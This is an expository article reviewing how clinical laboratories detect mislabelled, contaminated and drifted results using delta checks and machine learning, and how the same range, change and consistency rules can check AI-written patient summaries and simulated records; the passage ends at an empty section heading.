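In 2011, researchers used planted swaps to evaluate the delta checks in their own hospital laboratory, on two groups of inpatients. Mean corpuscular volume (MCV), the average size of a red blood cell, was the best single test by a considerable margin, with the highest positive predictive value and the fewest false alarms. The laboratory had chosen several of its limits by best guess, and the researchers predicted from the simulation that those for potassium and the anion gap would find extremely few mix-ups. The checks also performed differently in the two groups, so a limit tested in one hospital may not suit another.

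MCV works well because it changes little. Red cells circulate for about four months, so their average size shifts slowly, whereas a drip or a dialysis session can change potassium within hours. Yamashita, Ichihara and Miyamoto (2013), in *A novel weighted cumulative delta-check method*, measured the difference in a year of records from a large Japanese laboratory. They rescaled each test's results so that one unit was the standard deviation (SD) among healthy people. After they reduced the influence of extreme changes, a male patient's MCV changed from one visit to the next with an SD of 0.21 units, and his potassium with an SD of 1.03.

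Two unrelated healthy people differ on this scale with an SD of √2, or 1.41, for any test. A swap therefore produces MCV changes about 6.7 times as large as a patient's own, but potassium changes only 1.4 times as large. If both kinds of change follow a normal curve, the AUROC depends only on this ratio:

AUROC = (2 ÷ π) × arctan(ratio)

This calculation gives 0.91 for MCV and 0.60 for potassium. When Sürmeli and colleagues planted swaps in German hospital data, a model using MCV alone scored 0.89, close to the calculated value.

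Swapped samples are harder to detect in children. In *Optimized Delta Check Rules for Detecting Misidentified Specimens in Children*, Tan, Markus and colleagues (2020) reshuffled children's results for 57 tests and searched for the limit that classified the most pairs correctly. Even with the best limit, accuracy ranged from 0.50 to 0.81, and using absolute or relative changes made little difference. Wider limits quickly began to miss swapped samples, while tighter ones flagged too many correct results. Accuracy also correlated poorly with the index of individuality, so a laboratory can't rely on that index to choose its tests for children.

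### Combining several tests

A stranger's results are much less likely to match the patient's on eight tests at once than on potassium alone. Yamashita and colleagues combined the tests with a weighted average. They weighted the size of each test's change, in the rescaled units, by 1 ÷ SD², where SD is the standard deviation of the patient's own changes. MCV gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.21² = 22.7 and potassium a weight of 0.94, so one unit of change in MCV counts 24 times as much as one unit of change in potassium. On planted swaps, the AUROC rose from 0.944 with five tests to 0.976 with eight, and stayed at about 0.98 with ten or more.

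Later studies mostly used machine learning, in which a computer derives the rule from examples of swapped and unswapped pairs. Rosenbaum and Baron (2018) gave their model the current value of each test and its change since the last sample, and the model reached an AUROC of 0.97. G2 Intelligence, a trade publication, reports that at a detection rate of 80%, the model had a false alarm rate of 4% and a positive predictive value of 52%. Under the odds rule, those figures are consistent only if about 5% of samples are mix-ups. If 0.5% of samples were mix-ups, the same detection and false alarm rates would give a positive predictive value of about 9%.

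Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *A highly accurate delta check method using deep learning*, trained a neural network on 22 blood-count measurements from one Beijing hospital. They tested it at a second hospital, which used another manufacturer's analyser. The network detected 93% of swaps, with a false alarm rate of 6.75% and an AUROC of 0.977. It classified 93% of pairs correctly, compared with between 56% and 81% for delta checks on single tests.

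Much of that gap comes from using many tests at once. A revised version of Yamashita's weighted average, with no neural network, classified 91% correctly. The comparison also favoured the network because Zhou and colleagues removed about 3% of the most extreme changes before applying it, about 1% before applying the weighted average, and none before applying the single-test rules. Extreme changes in untouched pairs cause false alarms, and a working laboratory can't leave them out.

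Sürmeli and colleagues asked how many tests a model needs. They started with 799,721 samples from a hospital in Detmold and kept those with all nine blood-count measurements. They dropped samples taken within 90 days after a transfusion, which puts a donor's red cells into the patient's blood. They swapped only samples from the same ward on the same day, where real mix-ups are more likely, whereas Zhou and colleagues had matched patients at random. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on every possible combination of the nine tests.

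| Tests in the best combination | AUROC | Positive predictive value at 80% detection |
|---|---|---|
| MCV | 0.89 | 5% |
| MCV and variation in red cell size | 0.94 | 8% |
| The same two and haemoglobin | 0.96 | 9% |
| The same three and platelets | 0.97 | 16% |
| Six tests | 0.98 | 19% |
| All nine | 0.98 | 17% |

The predictive values assume that 0.5% of samples are mix-ups. Beyond six tests, the differences are within the margin of error, partly because the analyser calculates three of the nine measurements from the others, so they add no new information. The last column also shows that a high AUROC can reveal little about the positive predictive value, which doubles between three tests and six while the AUROC rises by only 0.02. With two tests, most of the swaps the model missed looked like ordinary changes, probably because the two patients happened to have similar blood.

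### Planted errors at a realistic rate

Even 17% may be too high, because mix-ups may affect fewer than 0.5% of samples. In another podcast interview, Clinical Chemistry's *A multianalyte machine learning model to detect wrong blood* (2025), Brendan Graham, a data scientist at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, cites earlier estimates of about one mix-up in 3,500 samples. At that rate, the nine-test model's positive predictive value would be about 1%.

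Graham and colleagues trained their model on data in which about half the blood counts were swapped, since a model learns poorly from a handful of examples. They then tested it on a second set in which swaps were rare. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026) reports that the model's positive predictive value, the share of its alerts that were correct, ranged from 0.01 to 0.67 for blood counts that included each type of white cell, and from 0.01 to 0.75 for simpler counts, depending only on the threshold for an alert. Clinicians told Graham's team that an alert would have to be right about 20% of the time. Graham says the model reached that level while missing few or none of the planted swaps.

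In live use, Farrell's group limited false alarms by investigating only the five most suspicious samples each week. More than 10% of those samples were real mix-ups.

Laboratory staff do worse than the models at this task. AHRQ PSNet's *Machine learning models outperform manual result review* summarises a comparison on blood counts in which the models detected more of the errors and raised fewer false alarms. In Farrell's simulation, having staff review the model's predictions lowered performance towards the level of staff working alone. He had expected staff and model to do best together, because staff could add their knowledge of physiology. He concluded that the model should flag samples for investigation without staff first deciding whether they agree.

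### Drifting instruments

Researchers usually measure how well a check detects drift by counting the patients whose results the fault affects before the alarm. *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control (PBRTQC)* (Lorde, Mahapatra and Kalaria, 2024) reviews experiments that compare running averages and similar statistics with methods that learn from past results. The table gives averages or medians from four of these experiments.

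| Test | Planted bias | Best conventional method | Learned method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chloride | 5% | 11 | 7.5 |
| Sodium | 2% | 83 | 57 |
| Alanine transaminase (a liver enzyme) | 16% | 126 | 52 |
| Creatinine | 12% | 200 | 56 |
| Lymphocyte count | Critical bias | 72 | 5 |
| Prostate-specific antigen | +0.1 µg/L | 245 | 9.5 |
| Red cell count | Range from −50% to +50% | 2,298 | 2,460 |

The first four biases equal the largest error the researchers considered allowable. The critical bias for lymphocytes is a quarter of the combined variation within and between people. A laboratory that measures 50 creatinines an hour would produce wrong results for four hours if detection took 200 patients, and for just over one hour if it took 56. In another experiment in the review, on five chemistry tests, a learned model detected the critical bias after 8 to 22 patients, while conventional methods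 took from 50 to more than 1,000.

The learned methods gain most of this speed by accounting for differences between patients. A plain running average needs wide limits because it also moves when the mix of patients changes. The method behind the first four rows adjusts each result for the patient's sex, department, diagnosis and inpatient status, then averages the adjusted results. Sampson and colleagues (2016) went further and predicted each of 14 chemistry results from the other 13 in the same sample. If an instrument starts to read albumin too high, the measured albumin repeatedly exceeds the prediction, and the system adds up the evidence until it crosses a threshold. This system, which also used the time of day and day of the week, needed 7 to 80 samples to detect a fault, compared with 87 to 172 for a simpler version that used only the test results.

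Red cell count is the exception in the table. On this test, the learned model did slightly worse than a plain weighted average, and both needed more than 2,000 patients. The model used eight pieces of information besides the result, including the analyser's brand and the patient's diagnosis. It did better than the plain average on the other nine tests in that experiment.

Any method can look fast if it raises enough false alarms, so the fairest comparisons set the same false alarm rate for every method. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad describe one such comparison by Su and colleagues on six tumour markers, substances that laboratories measure to follow cancer. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, a neural network reduced the number of affected patients by an average of 62%. This is smaller than the most striking gains in the table, but probably a better guide to what a laboratory could expect.

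None of this helps detect an error in a single sample. In the experiment that produced the first four rows, the researchers also planted random errors in individual results, and neither the adjusted nor the unadjusted averages detected them well.

### Contaminated samples

Nurses often draw blood from a patient who has a drip, and some of the intravenous (IV) fluid can get into the tube. Because the contamination is a simple mixture, researchers can calculate its effect. If fluid makes up a fraction *m* of the sample, then

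contaminated result = (1 − m) × true value + m × value in the fluid

Ordinary saline contains 154 mmol/L each of sodium and chloride, and no potassium or calcium. Suppose saline had made up 10% of the invented patient's sample on Monday. Her sodium would be 141 instead of 140, her chloride 109 instead of 104, her potassium 3.8 instead of 4.2 and her calcium 8.3 instead of 9.2. Only the calcium would be outside its reference interval, and only slightly. The potassium would have dropped by 10%, which is less than the Çanakkale delta limit of 14.4%. The sign of contamination is that all four results would have moved towards the composition of saline.

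Spies and colleagues tested whether a language model could recognise this pattern. In *GPT-4 Underperforms Experts in Detecting IV Fluid Contamination*, they simulated contamination at 10% and 25%, with 30 cases of plain saline and 30 of saline containing 5% dextrose, a sugar. They asked GPT-4 and eight healthcare workers with varied training to tell real results from contaminated ones. For plain saline, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy was 57% to 71% for GPT-4 and 73% to 80% for the staff. With dextrose, GPT-4 scored 57%, even though 10% contamination with that fluid is enough to raise glucose by several hundred mg/dL. The confidence reported with an answer did not indicate whether it was correct. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is far weaker than current models, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a language model could do now. The finding that trained people misjudged at least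 a fifth of the cases is more durable.

The same group then built a specialised model. Most of the mix-up studies used supervised learning, which needs labelled examples, but Spies told the Clinical Chemistry podcast that good labels for real contamination don't exist on a large scale. *Automating the Detection of IV Fluid Contamination Using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2024) describes a method that doesn't need labels and places samples with similar results close together on a map. The researchers mapped routine chemistry results from 312,721 patients. They also simulated adding ten common fluids to 54,000 samples, to see where contaminated blood would fall. Real samples that landed in the same regions were suspect. With the threshold set to flag 3 in every 1,000 results, experts who read the patients' charts judged 78 of 100 consecutive flags to be correct, and the laboratory's existing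 checks had missed 58 of them.

This model was less sensitive to mild contamination, which can still change several results enough to matter. *Prospective and External Validation of an Ensemble Learning Approach* (2025) describes a successor that combines a general model with separate models for particular fluids. At the hospital that developed it, the new system detected 86% of contaminated samples with a false alarm rate of 0.7%.

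### How far the results carry over to real errors

A planted swap is a close copy of a real one, because both put one patient's genuine results under another's name. However, the researcher has to guess which patients would be swapped with each other. Two patients on a kidney ward may resemble each other more than two patients chosen at random, which would make a real swap harder to detect, but Sürmeli and colleagues say that nobody has yet studied how much the choice matters. Researchers in Spain tested a model on equal numbers of real and simulated mix-ups, and it scored an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. That is encouraging, but the real mix-ups had all been caught already, so they were probably the more obvious cases.

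The Philadelphia hospital also looked for real mix-ups that nobody had caught. Some years earlier, it had begun requiring staff to scan a barcode on both the patient and the tube when taking blood, which prevents many mix-ups. If the model was detecting real mix-ups, it should flag fewer samples from after the change. Stephen Master, who heads the hospital's laboratory medicine division, reports that the model found mix-ups at about the rate estimated by other studies before the change, and at a significantly lower rate afterwards. This suggests that at least some of the flags were correct, since barcode scanning would be unlikely to reduce false alarms, but it doesn't confirm any individual flag.

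Simulated drift and contamination involve more guesswork. The drift experiments mostly shift every result suddenly by a constant amount, whereas a real instrument may drift gradually. Maucione, McLamb and colleagues (2026) compared simulated contamination with real cases in *Identification of IV fluid contamination in complete blood counts*. They trained models at two American institutions on blood counts with planted dilution, then tested them on 1,000 expert-reviewed real cases from each. The models use the patient's next result as well as the previous one, so they can count past errors but can't stop a new result before its release.

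The models had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.99 on planted errors. This measure averages the positive predictive value over all detection rates, and 1 is perfect. On real cases, it fell to 0.72 at one institution and 0.62 at the other. When Maucione and colleagues set the threshold so that about 81% of flags were correct, the models detected only 40% and 35% of the contaminated samples.

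The precision-recall measure probably fell mostly because contamination was rarer in the real samples, and to a lesser extent because real contamination is harder to recognise. Half the samples in the simulation were contaminated, compared with roughly 4% or 5% of the real ones, and this measure falls when errors are rarer even if the model ranks samples equally well. The AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common errors are, fell only from 0.99 to 0.97 at one institution and from 0.98 to 0.96 at the other.

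Moving a model to another laboratory can also change its performance. Patients, analysers and test-ordering habits differ between laboratories, and a model may have learned the peculiarities of the laboratory where it was trained. Zhou and colleagues' network kept its accuracy at a second hospital, but they had filtered the data from both hospitals in the same way. Seok and colleagues tested models for tumour markers on 215,339 results from three outside laboratories. According to Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, the models still outperformed conventional delta checks, but the margin varied by marker and laboratory.

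At an outside site, the successor model for contamination detected every contaminated sample in the test set, but its false alarm rate rose to 2%, from 0.7% at the original hospital. The Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of overall agreement between the model's flags and the true labels, fell from 0.747 to 0.387. These figures imply that about two-thirds of the flags were correct at the original hospital and only about 15% at the outside site. The fall came partly from the extra false alarms and partly from contamination being less common in the outside data.

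## What happens to flagged results in working laboratories

In the planted-error experiments, researchers knew which results were wrong and counted how many a check flagged. Surveys of working laboratories instead record what staff did about each real flag and what they found. These surveys can show how often a flag leads staff to find an error, but not how many errors a check misses, because staff rarely investigate a result that passes.

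### Delta alerts in 49 laboratories

*Delta check practices and outcomes* (Schifman, Talbert and Souers, 2017) covers delta alerts at 49 laboratories in Q-Probes, the College of American Pathologists' programme for comparing laboratories. Each laboratory recorded up to 100 testing episodes with at least one alert. The 4,505 episodes included 6,541 alerts, and staff attributed most of the episodes to real changes in the patient.

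| Cause | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Change in the patient's condition | 1,472 |
| Treatment | 1,318 |
| Transfusion | 846 |
| Interference from something in the sample, such as burst red cells | 77 |
| Contamination | 62 |
| Clotting | 51 |
| Mislabelling | 12 |
| Fault in the measurement | 5 |
| Other testing problem | 27 |

The last six rows are testing problems, which total 234 episodes, or about 1 in 19. Older studies found similar or lower yields. Straseski's *The Delta Check in Action* reports that 0.4% to 6% of delta alerts reveal a specimen error.

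The laboratory reported the results unchanged and without comment in 55.8% of episodes, and withheld results in 3.0%. In early figures from the same survey, published in CAP Today (Ford, 2015), staff neither changed a result nor suspected a problem in 94% of episodes.

The true share of errors was probably somewhat higher, because many alerts got little attention. A quarter of the laboratories took no action in at least 36% of episodes, and a tenth took none in almost 80% or more. Responses also varied by test, with staff acting on 86% of alerts for potassium and haemoglobin but only 47% of those for glucose.

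Staff also rarely checked the earlier sample, even though it could be the source of the error. If Monday's result was wrong and Wednesday's is right, a delta check flags Wednesday's. According to Ford, 23.8% of the testing problems involved the earlier sample, yet laboratories checked the current sample 36 times as often as the earlier one. When staff suspected a problem and drew fresh blood, the new result still differed from the earlier one 69.4% of the time. Either the patient had really changed or the earlier result was wrong, and staff could tell which only by checking the earlier sample.

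The tests that do best on planted swaps found fewer problems in practice than some others. Staff found a testing problem in 14% of the potassium alerts they investigated, compared with 11.9% for sodium, 4.2% for haemoglobin and 2.5% for creatinine. Creatinine ought to be much better than potassium at exposing a mix-up, but only 12 of the 234 problems were mix-ups. Burst red cells, which release potassium, and contamination with intravenous fluid were far more common, and both disturb electrolytes. Creatinine also often changes because the patient is ill. When researchers at one hospital read the charts behind 254 creatinine results that had moved by 60% or more, they attributed 232 to disease or dialysis and 3 to laboratory error.

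The survey supports one finding from the experiments, that several tests together are more informative than one. Episodes with more alerts led to more action and more discovered problems.

### Mislabelled samples caught at the door

Delta checks find so few mix-ups partly because laboratories have already caught many of them. *Right Patient, Wrong Sample* (Astion, 2006) explains that staff detect most mislabelling when a tube arrives, before anything is measured, by comparing two identifiers on the tube, such as name and date of birth, with those on the request. Delta checks are the second most common way of finding these errors.

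Valenstein, Raab and Walsh (2006), in *Identification errors involving clinical laboratories*, asked 120 institutions to record every identification error they discovered over five weeks. The laboratories had caught 85% of these errors before releasing a result. For every million tests, they released 55 results with a patient identification error. About one identification error in 18 led to an adverse event, mostly a material inconvenience without permanent harm. Ford (2005), in *Catching ID errors where it counts*, reports that a quarter of the laboratories caught at least 95% of their errors before release and another quarter caught less than 70%.

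The 85% is a share of only the errors that somebody eventually noticed, so the real figure must be lower, though nobody knows by how much. Published surveys put mislabelling at well under 1 sample in 1,000, but Astion says pathologists who track it in their own hospitals typically find 2 or 3 in 1,000.

Comparing the identifiers on a tube and its request catches a labelling error only if they differ. In a case that Astion describes, a phlebotomist drew blood from a 54-year-old man awaiting knee surgery and put another patient's labels on every tube. The request probably carried the same wrong labels, so the tubes passed the check on arrival. The man's haemoglobin result appeared under the other patient's name and was far from that patient's value the day before. A technician decided to investigate and discovered the mistake, which also affected the tube used to match blood for transfusion.

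### Rules in daily use

Some laboratories have tested individual rules on real errors. Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro applied their delta limits to 43 erroneous reports from early 2018, 31 from samples contaminated with intravenous fluid and 12 from mislabelled samples. The table shows how many reports each limit caught, out of those that included the test.

| Test | Contaminated samples caught | Mislabelled samples caught |
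|---|---|---|
| Potassium | 21 of 30 | 6 of 12 |
| Glucose | 21 of 31 | 3 of 12 |
| Haemoglobin | 17 of 30 | 6 of 12 |
| Creatinine | 15 of 31 | 10 of 12 |
| Albumin | 9 of 18 | 5 of 5 |
| Mean corpuscular volume | 6 of 30 | 4 of 12 |

Mean corpuscular volume, the best single test for planted swaps, did poorly here, although 12 cases are too few to say much. The first five tests together caught all 43 errors, but staff had already found these errors through the laboratory's usual checks, so the sample leaves out any that those checks missed. The limits would also create a lot of work. Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro set each one to flag 10% of ordinary pairs, so if the five tests varied independently, 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% of samples with all five would be flagged. The real share would be lower, because the tests often change together, but it would still be high.

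A rule for falsely high glucose had the opposite weakness. In *Detection of preanalytic laboratory testing errors using a statistically guided protocol*, Baron, Mermel and colleagues (2012) used an algorithm on past cases to find what separated real high results from false ones caused by drawing blood through a line carrying sugar solution. The warning signs of a false result were a glucose above 37 mmol/L, a 30-day average glucose below 10.3 and an anion gap below 16.5. The anion gap helps because acids often build up in a real diabetic emergency and widen it.

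Lorde and colleagues report that, in use, the resulting rule caught 14 of 43 spurious glucose results above 28 mmol/L and raised no false alarms. It caught 14 of the 19 spurious results above 44 mmol/L but none of the 24 between 28 and 44, where a wrong result can still lead to wrong treatment. Baron and colleagues nevertheless report that the rule significantly improved on the laboratory's earlier performance.

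The Shanghai autoverification system replaced an older one that used limits chosen by experienced staff. Zhu and colleagues ran both systems on the 20,996 reports that their expert panel had reviewed.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Reports released automatically | 49.5% | 73.9% |
| Good reports held back | 8,997 | 4,119 |
| Reports released against the experts' judgement | 203 | 442 |

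Compared with the old system, the new one missed more than twice as many reports that the experts would have stopped, although Zhu and colleagues call the two comparable in effectiveness. The new system saved 5,117 reviews but missed 239 more of these reports, or about one extra miss for every 21 reviews saved. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how serious the missed problems were, which the study doesn't report.

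The new system also has 13 cross-result rules, nine of them new. Zhu and colleagues added these because some faults change the relation between two results without making either extreme. One rule requires the sodium-to-chloride ratio to be between 1.33 and 1.46. The invented patient's true ratio on Monday was 140 ÷ 104 = 1.35, which passes. With 10% saline in the tube, it would have been 141 ÷ 109 = 1.29, and the software would have held the report even though both values were normal.

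Pass rates rose at all 20 hospitals, but the limits from Shanghai suited some laboratories better than others. At the hospital with the lowest rate, the new system released 43% of reports automatically, an increase of 19% over the old system. Replacing the Shanghai delta limits with ones from the hospital's own data brought the increase to 49%.

Errors among passed results are harder to measure than the pass rate. *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* describes a system that released 75.2% of 57,488 specimens over three months in 2022. In an earlier trial, two senior technologists reviewed 151 specimens that had passed and found no errors. Their finding is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 2%, which would be about 860 of the specimens released in those three months. The technologists also couldn't have recognised a plausible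 result from the wrong patient.

### Finding out whether a flagged result is wrong

After a result is flagged, staff still have to find out what happened, and each check can reveal only certain faults. Measuring the same tube again may expose an air bubble or a sampling fault. Inspecting the tube may reveal burst cells, a clot or the wrong additive. Neither helps with a mislabelled or contaminated sample, which usually has to be replaced with fresh blood. In the survey of 49 laboratories, the median laboratory reviewed the patient's clinical information in 38% of episodes, retested the current sample in 25% and checked it in another way in 20%.

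At the Shanghai laboratory, the response depends on which rule the result failed. If a result breaks a logical rule, such as direct bilirubin exceeding total bilirubin, staff must find the fault and repeat the test before they release the report. A low creatinine with a high urea suggests that a drug has interfered with the creatinine measurement, so staff repeat that measurement by another method. After a limit or delta alert, they first read the patient's history. They release the result if the history explains it and repeat the test otherwise.

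The wrong follow-up can make a good alert useless. In the transfusion accident that Yenice describes, and Straseski recounts in more detail, staff had drawn the wrong patient's blood. The laboratory telephoned the ward about the change in mean corpuscular volume, and a nurse acknowledged the call. The laboratory then released all the results, although confirming the measurements couldn't show whose blood was in the tube. The patient survived the reaction because a weakened immune system made it less severe. In the case Astion describes, a similar alert prevented harm because the technician asked where the sample had come from.

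Fast follow-up makes false alarms easier to tolerate. Yilmaz and colleagues' drift monitor has a false alarm rate of 14%, which they acknowledge is high for this kind of monitoring. Each alarm goes by text message to three specialists. The one on duty retrieves the recent results and sorts them by analyser to see whether one machine is responsible. This takes about five minutes, and the specialist measures control material only if the pattern looks suspicious.

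### Alerts that people learn to ignore

Most flags take longer to resolve, and staff who repeatedly find no error stop investigating. Karger (2017), in *To Delta Check or Not to Delta Check*, describes a review of the delta checks at the laboratory she directs, which serves a children's hospital in Minneapolis. She found that technologists habitually ignored certain alerts because there were too many to assess individually. Some checks were out of date and found few errors, but they still stopped results from being released automatically.

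If 2.5% of creatinine alerts reveal a problem, a technologist who releases every flagged creatinine result without looking will be right 39 times out of 40 and may never hear about the other one. Paul Valenstein, who led the 120-institution survey, told Ford that people grow complacent because the odds of harm are low. He compared the alerts to the fire alarms in his hospital: "I ignore them because they're all tests."

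If staff dismiss some of a check's alerts, the check will stop fewer errors than its detection rate in an experiment suggests. A check that flags 80% of errors will stop only 40% of them if staff investigate a random half of its alerts. Adding another check can even reduce the number of errors caught if its false alarms make staff less careful with alerts from the existing checks.

Laboratory specialists disagree about how many tests should have delta checks. *Delta Checks in the clinical laboratory* (Randell and Yenice, 2019) recommends choosing tests very selectively and then counting true and false alerts. Schifman and colleagues found that laboratories with delta checks on more tests discovered more problems, and they suggest using more. Both can be right if staff give priority to samples in which several test results have changed, instead of treating every alert alike. Karger advises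 reviewing existing checks regularly, which no regulation required when she gave the interview. She also notes that laboratories have no agreed standard for how many false alarms are acceptable to catch one real error.

### Surprising results that are true

Since most flagged results are correct, a laboratory also needs a quick way to release them. In Çanakkale, the most common reason for holding a result was a value outside the limits, and sick patients often have such values. Discarding doubtful results carries risks because they have to be replaced. Straseski points out that a new sample can be hard to obtain, delays treatment and, in newborns, takes blood that the patient can hardly spare.

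Even a short delay can matter when a result is critical. *Critical value repeats* (Paxton, 2010) reports on a survey of 86 laboratories. About 61% of them always repeated a critical chemistry result before reporting it. The median delay from repeating was at least 10 to 14 minutes in a quarter of the laboratories, and at least 17 to 21 minutes in a tenth. One laboratory in five knew of a case in the past year in which clinicians believed that such a delay had harmed a patient's care.

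The repeat offered little protection in return. In chemistry, 79% of laboratories usually ran it on the same analyser, which would reproduce a calibration fault. Donald Karcher, who co-wrote the survey, had stopped routine repeats at his hospital in the mid-1990s. For delta alerts, his laboratory calls the clinician as soon as possible and asks whether the new value fits the patient or whether someone might have mislabelled the tube. This gets a correct result to the clinician quickly, and the clinician is also the person best placed to notice a wrong one.

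## Range, change and consistency rules applied to AI outputs

The laboratory's three rules also apply to any AI output from which a program can extract numbers, dates or codes. A limit check becomes a range rule, a delta check becomes a change rule, and a cross-result check becomes a cross-field rule. An AI-written summary of a medical record is easier to check than a laboratory result in one respect, because the record is still available for comparison.

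### Checking an AI-written patient summary

Suppose a language model summarises the invented patient's stay as follows:

> A 60-year-old woman was admitted on Monday 2 March and discharged on Friday 6 March after six days. On Monday her sodium was 14.0 mmol/L and her potassium 4.7. By Wednesday her creatinine had risen from 0.9 to 1.9 mg/dL and her potassium to 7.4, probably because of her new blood-pressure tablet. She has no drug allergies.

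Software breaks the text into fields, each with a quantity, a value, a unit and a date. It then applies a range rule with wide limits, a change rule, and several rules that check fields against each other.

| Claim in the summary | Entry in the record | Rule that flags it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium 14.0 on Monday | 140 | Range | Hold |
| Creatinine up from 0.9 to 1.9 | 0.9 on both days | Change | Hold |
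| Stay of six days | 2 to 6 March | Cross-field | Hold |
| Potassium 7.4 on Wednesday | 7.4 | Change, cross-field | Hold |
| Potassium 4.7 on Monday | 4.2 | None | Hold, but only after comparison with the record |
| No drug allergies | None | None | Ask |

The range rule flags the impossible sodium of 14.0. A creatinine of 1.9 passes that rule because such values are common in hospitals, but the change rule flags it because a 111% rise in two days is more than twice what even the Seoul laboratory allows. The consistency rule flags the length of stay because it doesn't match the two dates, which are four days apart. Software can resolve all three flags by looking up the record, which is much quicker than a new blood test.

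The model correctly copied the potassium of 7.4 from a record that was itself wrong, so a comparison with the record would pass it. The laboratory's contamination rule still catches it, because calcium and alkaline phosphatase from the same tube are low. The potassium of 4.7 is the summary's error, as the record is correct. Since 4.7 is a normal value, only a comparison with the record will reveal the mistake.

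The record contains nothing about allergies, so neither a rule nor a comparison can show whether that claim is right. The software should ask the ward and leave the field blank until the ward answers. *Concordance Plausibility Check for Intervention-Conditioned Human Digital Twins* (Farzi, Kipps and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar set of outcomes (pass, fail or indeterminate) for models that predict how a patient would respond to a treatment.

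Cross-field rules suit any document in which some numbers can be calculated from others. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (2026) describes a system that checks whether counts, percentages, denominators and totals agree in clinical trial reports. Each study team can add its own rules. If a report gives 12 of 80 patients as 18%, at least one of the three numbers is wrong, regardless of the trial's actual results.

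### Simulated records that look real

The closest AI counterpart to the laboratory's range and change rules comes from a system that simulates hospital stays. *EHR2Path* (Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model on MIMIC-IV, a research database covering about 300,000 patients. The model predicts the next hour of a patient's record, and feeding each prediction back into the model produces a simulated stay.

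To test whether these stays were realistic, Pellegrini and colleagues flagged any value outside the 1st to 99th percentile for that measurement, and any change between consecutive steps larger than 99% of real changes. A cross-field rule required systolic blood pressure to be at least as high as diastolic, with the mean pressure between them. They also flagged periods with more drug starts and stops than 99% of real periods. They applied the same rules to matching periods from real patients.

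| Data and rule | Generated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency vital signs: outside range | 0.47% | 1.07% |
| Emergency vital signs: jump too large | 0.39% | 1.08% |
| Emergency vital signs: inconsistent blood pressures | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Intensive care vital signs: outside range | 0.28% | 1.69% |
| Intensive care vital signs: jump too large | 0.08% | 0.98% |
| Intensive care vital signs: inconsistent blood pressures | 0.00% | 0.17% |
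| Laboratory results: outside range | 0.23% | 1.55% |
| Laboratory results: jump too large | 2.69% | 4.58% |
| Intensive care infusions and drugs: too many changes | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Hospital medicines: too many changes | 0.0% | 0.8% |

The generated data broke most of the rules less often than the real data did. This shows that the generated values resemble real ones, but not that they are right for the patient. A model that predicted an average heart rate for every patient at every hour would never break the range or change rule, but it would miss every patient who was deteriorating. The generated data may also break the rules too rarely. Real patients have extreme values, and a simulation that produces only a sixth as many in intensive care is probably smoothing out the sickest hours.

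Other tests of the same model show that plausible predictions can be wrong. In 500 simulations, Pellegrini and colleagues compared the model's predictions with whether each patient left intensive care within three days. The model was right in 69% of cases and predicted discharge too early in 21.8%. In a separate test, it predicted only 16% of the deaths that occurred within 24 hours, while a version trained for that question predicted 72%. A simulation in which the patient recovers and goes home breaks none of the rules, even if the real patient died. Farzi and colleagues point out that clinical knowledge can rule out an implausible prediction but can't supply an outcome that nobody observed.

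### Comparing each claim with the record

A summary of an existing record allows a stronger test, because each claim should have a counterpart in the record. Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025) built a checker that makes this comparison without a text-generating model (*Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation*). It splits the summary and the record into single claims, each with a subject, an attribute, a value and a time. It then matches each summary claim to the record claim closest in meaning and applies fixed rules.

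| Check | Example of a summary that fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL | The record has 2.1 for the same time |
| Timing | Fever ended before discharge | In the record, it lasted until discharge |
| Negation | No antibiotics given | The record has three days of antibiotics |
| Implication | Pneumonia, with no antibiotics listed | A rule links pneumonia to antibiotics |
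| Mutual exclusion | On a breathing tube and breathing room air unaided | Both cannot be true at once |

A sixth check looks for important events in the record that the summary omits. The implication rules are the least reliable of the six because they have exceptions for some illnesses. A patient with viral pneumonia, for example, may not need antibiotics.

Zeba and colleagues tested the checker on 3,786 claims from 104 AI-written discharge summaries. They report a precision of 89% and a recall of 82% for recognising supported claims. Their counts imply that 944 claims were unsupported and that the checker flagged 656 of them, a detection rate of 69.5%. It also flagged about 502 of the 2,842 supported claims, a false alarm rate of 18%. About 57% of its flags were right, and 11% of the claims it passed were unsupported. If 5% of claims had been unsupported instead of 25%, only about 17% of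 the flags would have been right at the same detection and false alarm rates.

Some of the results are hard to interpret. Two clinicians judged 97 of the 104 summaries consistent with the record, which is surprising if a quarter of the claims lacked support, unless most of the unsupported claims were trivial. Zeba and colleagues removed one check at a time and concluded from the fall in precision and recall that all six were needed. However, removing a check can only turn flags into passes, so the system should recognise at least as many supported claims as before, yet the reported recall fell every time.

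The checker also depends on extracting the claims correctly. On a hand-annotated subset, 91.5% of the extracted claims matched the annotations exactly, and the errors included missing dates and values attached to the wrong attribute. A date error can make the checker compare Monday's creatinine with Wednesday's and flag a correct summary.

Even with perfect extraction, a check can't settle a claim that the source doesn't cover. Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy AI for Medicine*, call it a coverage gap when the source neither supports nor contradicts a claim. They asked a language model 15 questions about each of 100 clinical trials and checked the answers against a database. When the model had only the trial's title, 29% of its answers fell into the gap, compared with 2% when it had a curated summary. They suspected that many of the title-only answers were inventions.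 With the full trial record, 16% fell into the gap, but those answers seemed more likely to be true details that the database lacked. A rule that treated every claim in the gap the same way would therefore either let inventions through or discard true details.

### Missing values filled in as normal

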